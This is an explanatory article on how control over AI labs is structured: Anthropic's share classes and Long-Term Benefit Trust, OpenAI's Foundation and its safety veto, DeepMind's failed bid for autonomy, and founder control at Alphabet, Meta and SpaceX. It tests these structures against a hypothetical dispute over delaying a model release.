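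Directors have less freedom when they cannot connect a decision to shareholders' interests. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at the classified advertising website Craigslist because its founders had openly adopted it to protect the site's public-service culture. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter. Its directors might have thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police public debate, he says, but his 2022 offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties. Courts have let some boards reject a high bid they considered too low, but distrust of the buyer is a much weaker legal reason.

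A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. If Twitter had been one, its directors could have considered more than the price when deciding whether to sell the company. Delaware law does not specify how much weight each interest should get, so two boards could make opposite decisions about the same model and both comply.

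Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's share price in early December, $2 million bought about 17,000 shares, which a pension fund could easily hold. A hospital patient harmed by a criminal's use of Claude would have no right to sue on this ground. Even a shareholder with enough stock would probably lose, because courts uphold any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could have made.

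The law therefore permits caution but does little to require it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that public benefit status does not make directors accountable to anyone besides shareholders. A company can also give up the status. Since 2020, Delaware has required only a simple majority of votes to remove it, unless the company's charter sets a higher threshold. Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023, but by May 2024, while he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, xAI had dropped the status.

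### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic added two further layers of control, one giving its founders most of the votes and the other giving an independent trust most of the board seats. The table draws on *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (NDTV Profit).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
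|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders and the founders, among others | One per share, but 49.9% in total on most matters | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
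| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters only | No |

Anthropic's seven founders do not need to own much of the company to control it. Each has about 240 million Class A shares. Together they appear to own about 10% of the company, since the 846.8 million shares that Anthropic put into a public benefit fund are about 5%. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and still 50.1% of the votes.

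Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of them can decide most shareholder questions, and the others can outvote Dario Amodei. If no majority forms, the share generally follows the split among Class A votes. The arrangement starts to end once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The company takes the share back 450 days later, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic: Who controls the votes after he enters the stock exchange?*

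After that, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Each year, shareholders could replace only about a third of the directors they elect, which would slow a hostile takeover. The trust would keep its own seats.

Anthropic's trust has five seats, one of them vacant. Its members are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They hold no shares in the company. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that Anthropic pays them hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and that they often attend board meetings. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.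 None of the four made a career in AI safety, so they would have to rely on others to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

The trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors by itself, and shareholders, led by the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. Reports that the trust appoints four directors are correct but omit this condition. Ortutay reported that the founders are expected to control the nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on it. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such committees, but it exempts companies with a controlling holder, which Anthropic has in the trust.

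Outside investors once had more power over the trust. Lawyers who helped design it explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could act as a check on the trustees, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. A 2024 post on LessWrong, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised the concern that large investors such as Amazon and Google might use that power. The listing partly addressed this concern, since both companies now hold shares without votes. But it also gave the people the trust is meant to watch more power to end it. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reported that dissolving the trust now requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting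 rights.

### A dispute over a three-month delay

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that would bring in $3 billion a month, and its safety researchers ask for three more months of tests. Waiting would cost $9 billion in sales.

At Anthropic, Dario Amodei and his executives decide first whether to wait. If they do, the delay will almost certainly hold. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, and a lawsuit would have almost no chance, because the company warned investors in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose.

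Now suppose Amodei wants to release the model immediately. The trust cannot forbid it or dismiss him. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. The researchers would have to persuade the board, probably through its safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A majority of the full board could order the tests or replace Amodei.

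The trust can be certain of only three of the seven board seats, one short of a majority. If its three directors vote to wait and the shareholders' three vote to release, the seventh director decides. If that director favours release, the trust has no quick remedy, because it needs the nominating committee's consent to remove the seventh director. If the seventh director wants to wait but one of the trust's three votes for release, the trust can replace its own director and win the next vote by four to three.

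If the board votes to wait, the founders can also try to dissolve the trust, but a single founder who sides with the trustees can prevent it. Even if all seven agreed, a listed company usually needs several weeks to hold a shareholder vote, which might use up much of the three months. The threat could still work. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told McQue that in a fight over whether to hold back a model, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their rights.

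Employees matter in such a fight because they have a lot of money to lose. Anthropic's 5,300 staff hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, an average of about $44 million each. If the delay cut the share price by 5%, the average employee would lose $2.2 million on paper. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees' special shares would serve as tie-breakers on some issues. According to Mowshowitz, staff receive those shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. This gives more influence to people who care about more than their own wealth, though they may also want their charities to receive as much as possible.

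At the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from admitting outside evaluators. The two statements may be compatible if Amodei was referring only to tests on particular models. If he was promising more than that, nobody outside the company could enforce the promise, and the decision within the company would follow the steps above.

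### OpenAI before and after November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary. Their duty was to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and they had no duty to raise profits for the subsidiary's shareholders.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* described pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity. Altman returned five days after his removal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

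The evidence is mixed on whether the episode was a fight over safety, as people often describe it. In March 2024, a law firm hired by OpenAI to review the removal concluded that it followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety. Former directors later testified in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had misled them. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a board blocked a dangerous model. It is much stronger evidence that a board with full legal power over a chief executive can still lose if the staff can leave together and a partner with enough computers is willing to hire them.

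OpenAI proposed in December 2024 that its for-profit company run without the nonprofit's control so that it could raise more capital. It dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. In October 2025 the for-profit company became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand extra safeguards or stop a release, even if the company's own rules would allow it. Under the terms agreed with Delaware, the company's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, which is a stricter duty than the usual balancing of purpose and profit. The attorneys general can also hold OpenAI to its promises, so public officials can act for people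 who own no shares.

In the hypothetical dispute, OpenAI's committee could order the three months of tests even if Altman objected, and shareholders could not legally reverse the order, but Anthropic's trust has no comparable veto.

It is less certain whether the committee would use its power. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried says in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that Altman chose the present board himself. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, although Delaware required the committee's chair to stay off it. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation also has a financial stake in the company it oversees. Its 26% share is worth about $325 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so a delay that lowered the valuation by a tenth would cost it more than $30 billion that it could have given away.

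In May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Musk in his lawsuit, which removed one threat to OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI had taken the word "safely" out of its mission statement, but Fried thought this mattered little as long as the committee kept its veto. He was more concerned about the planned stock-market listing, because he expects OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to change the terms if investors dislike the structure. The committee is not publicly known to have overruled the company's executives on a release. The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 did not test its veto, because OpenAI's head of safety systems defended the decision.

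### DeepMind's attempt to gain autonomy

DeepMind's founders wanted this kind of protection within an integrated firm. When Google bought the company in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never disclosed the board's members. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. They proposed one that nonprofit organisations use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in April 2021.

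DeepMind had little bargaining power. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt that year. Few other investors would have paid so much for research with hardly any products, and Google had no reason to give up control of something it was paying for. Two years after the talks failed, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain.

Google can also change the principles its researchers work under. DeepMind's founders had said that the terms of the 2014 sale to Google barred military use of their technology. In February 2025 Google removed a promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance from its public principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, so he supported the change, at least in public. Staff who had joined because of the earlier promise had no charter to appeal to.

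### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, together hold slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares, Weinberg reported. Musk has about 82% of the votes in SpaceX. These founders can replace their companies' boards, and Zuckerberg and Musk are also chief executives.

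| Company | Who chooses most directors | Where safety review sits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust, but one seat also needs the nominating committee's consent | A committee of the company's board |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | A committee of the Foundation's board, with a veto |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin | Internal councils at Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Executives who apply the company's framework |
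| SpaceX | Musk | No meaningful safety team, in the judgement of the AI Safety Index's reviewers |

Google DeepMind's councils include specialists who can recommend delaying a model, but they are employees, and Alphabet's executives can overrule them. In 2024 Alphabet's shareholders voted down a proposal to write oversight of AI into the charter of the board's audit committee. In the White House accord of September 2026, Google, Meta and xAI each promised that an independent board committee would oversee its safety controls, though a controlling founder can still replace the committee's members.

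A regulator can make a committee harder to replace. After its privacy scandals, Facebook, now Meta, settled with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 and agreed to create an independent privacy committee on its board. An independent nominating committee chooses the members, and only a supermajority of directors can dismiss them. No government has yet required the same for frontier AI.

Founder control protects long projects from impatient investors, and it does not seem to hurt stock returns. Lichtenberg cited figures from finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed in the US since 1980. Those with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. The comparison doesn't prove that founder control improves results, because investors may accept it only from companies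 they already expect to do well.

Founder control also shuts out shareholders who want more caution. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns over children's safety, after resisting activist shareholders on the issue for years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The founders' share at Anthropic would likewise shut out cautious shareholders if the company's leaders became careless.

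### When guardians and owners disagree

Fried and Idan Reiter argue that bodies like OpenAI's old board can defeat their own purpose. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner, and several US states sold Unilever investments in response. The next year Unilever gave the Israeli partner permanent rights to the brand in Israel and the territories it controls, the outcome the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its whole ice cream business.

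Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed and the directors and researchers most worried about safety left. He preferred Anthropic's design because the investors' power to remove the trustees would stop the trustees from going too far. But he said this in June 2026, before the listing gave the founders a veto over any attempt to end the trust.

Ben & Jerry's is an imperfect guide to AI companies. Gioino links the dispute to a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion in Unilever's market value, but Unilever's failed bid for a large consumer-health business in January 2022 also pushed down its shares. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind, and Anthropic's have not yet faced an open conflict. Foundations have controlled large Danish companies, including the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, for decades without similar crises. Those foundations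 own a large part of the business, so they rarely have to choose between its purpose and its profits.

Anthropic came closer to a test of its purpose in early 2026, when it refused the Pentagon's demands over surveillance and autonomous killing. But the executives made that decision themselves, so the trust did not have to overrule anyone, and Anthropic's sales were growing so fast that it could afford to lose a customer. Axios suggested that such disputes could lead investors to pay less for shares in a public benefit corporation, but any discount was too small to prevent a record share offering.

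An integrated firm's research division can survive for years without a successful product, as DeepMind did, but it stays independent only as long as the parent's executives allow it. A lab's charter gives its purpose a firmer legal basis, but it does not bind the companies that supply the lab's computers or the employees who could leave. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023, but its offer to hire OpenAI's staff helped reverse the board's decision to fire Sam Altman within five days. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but Anthropic runs much of Claude on their machines.
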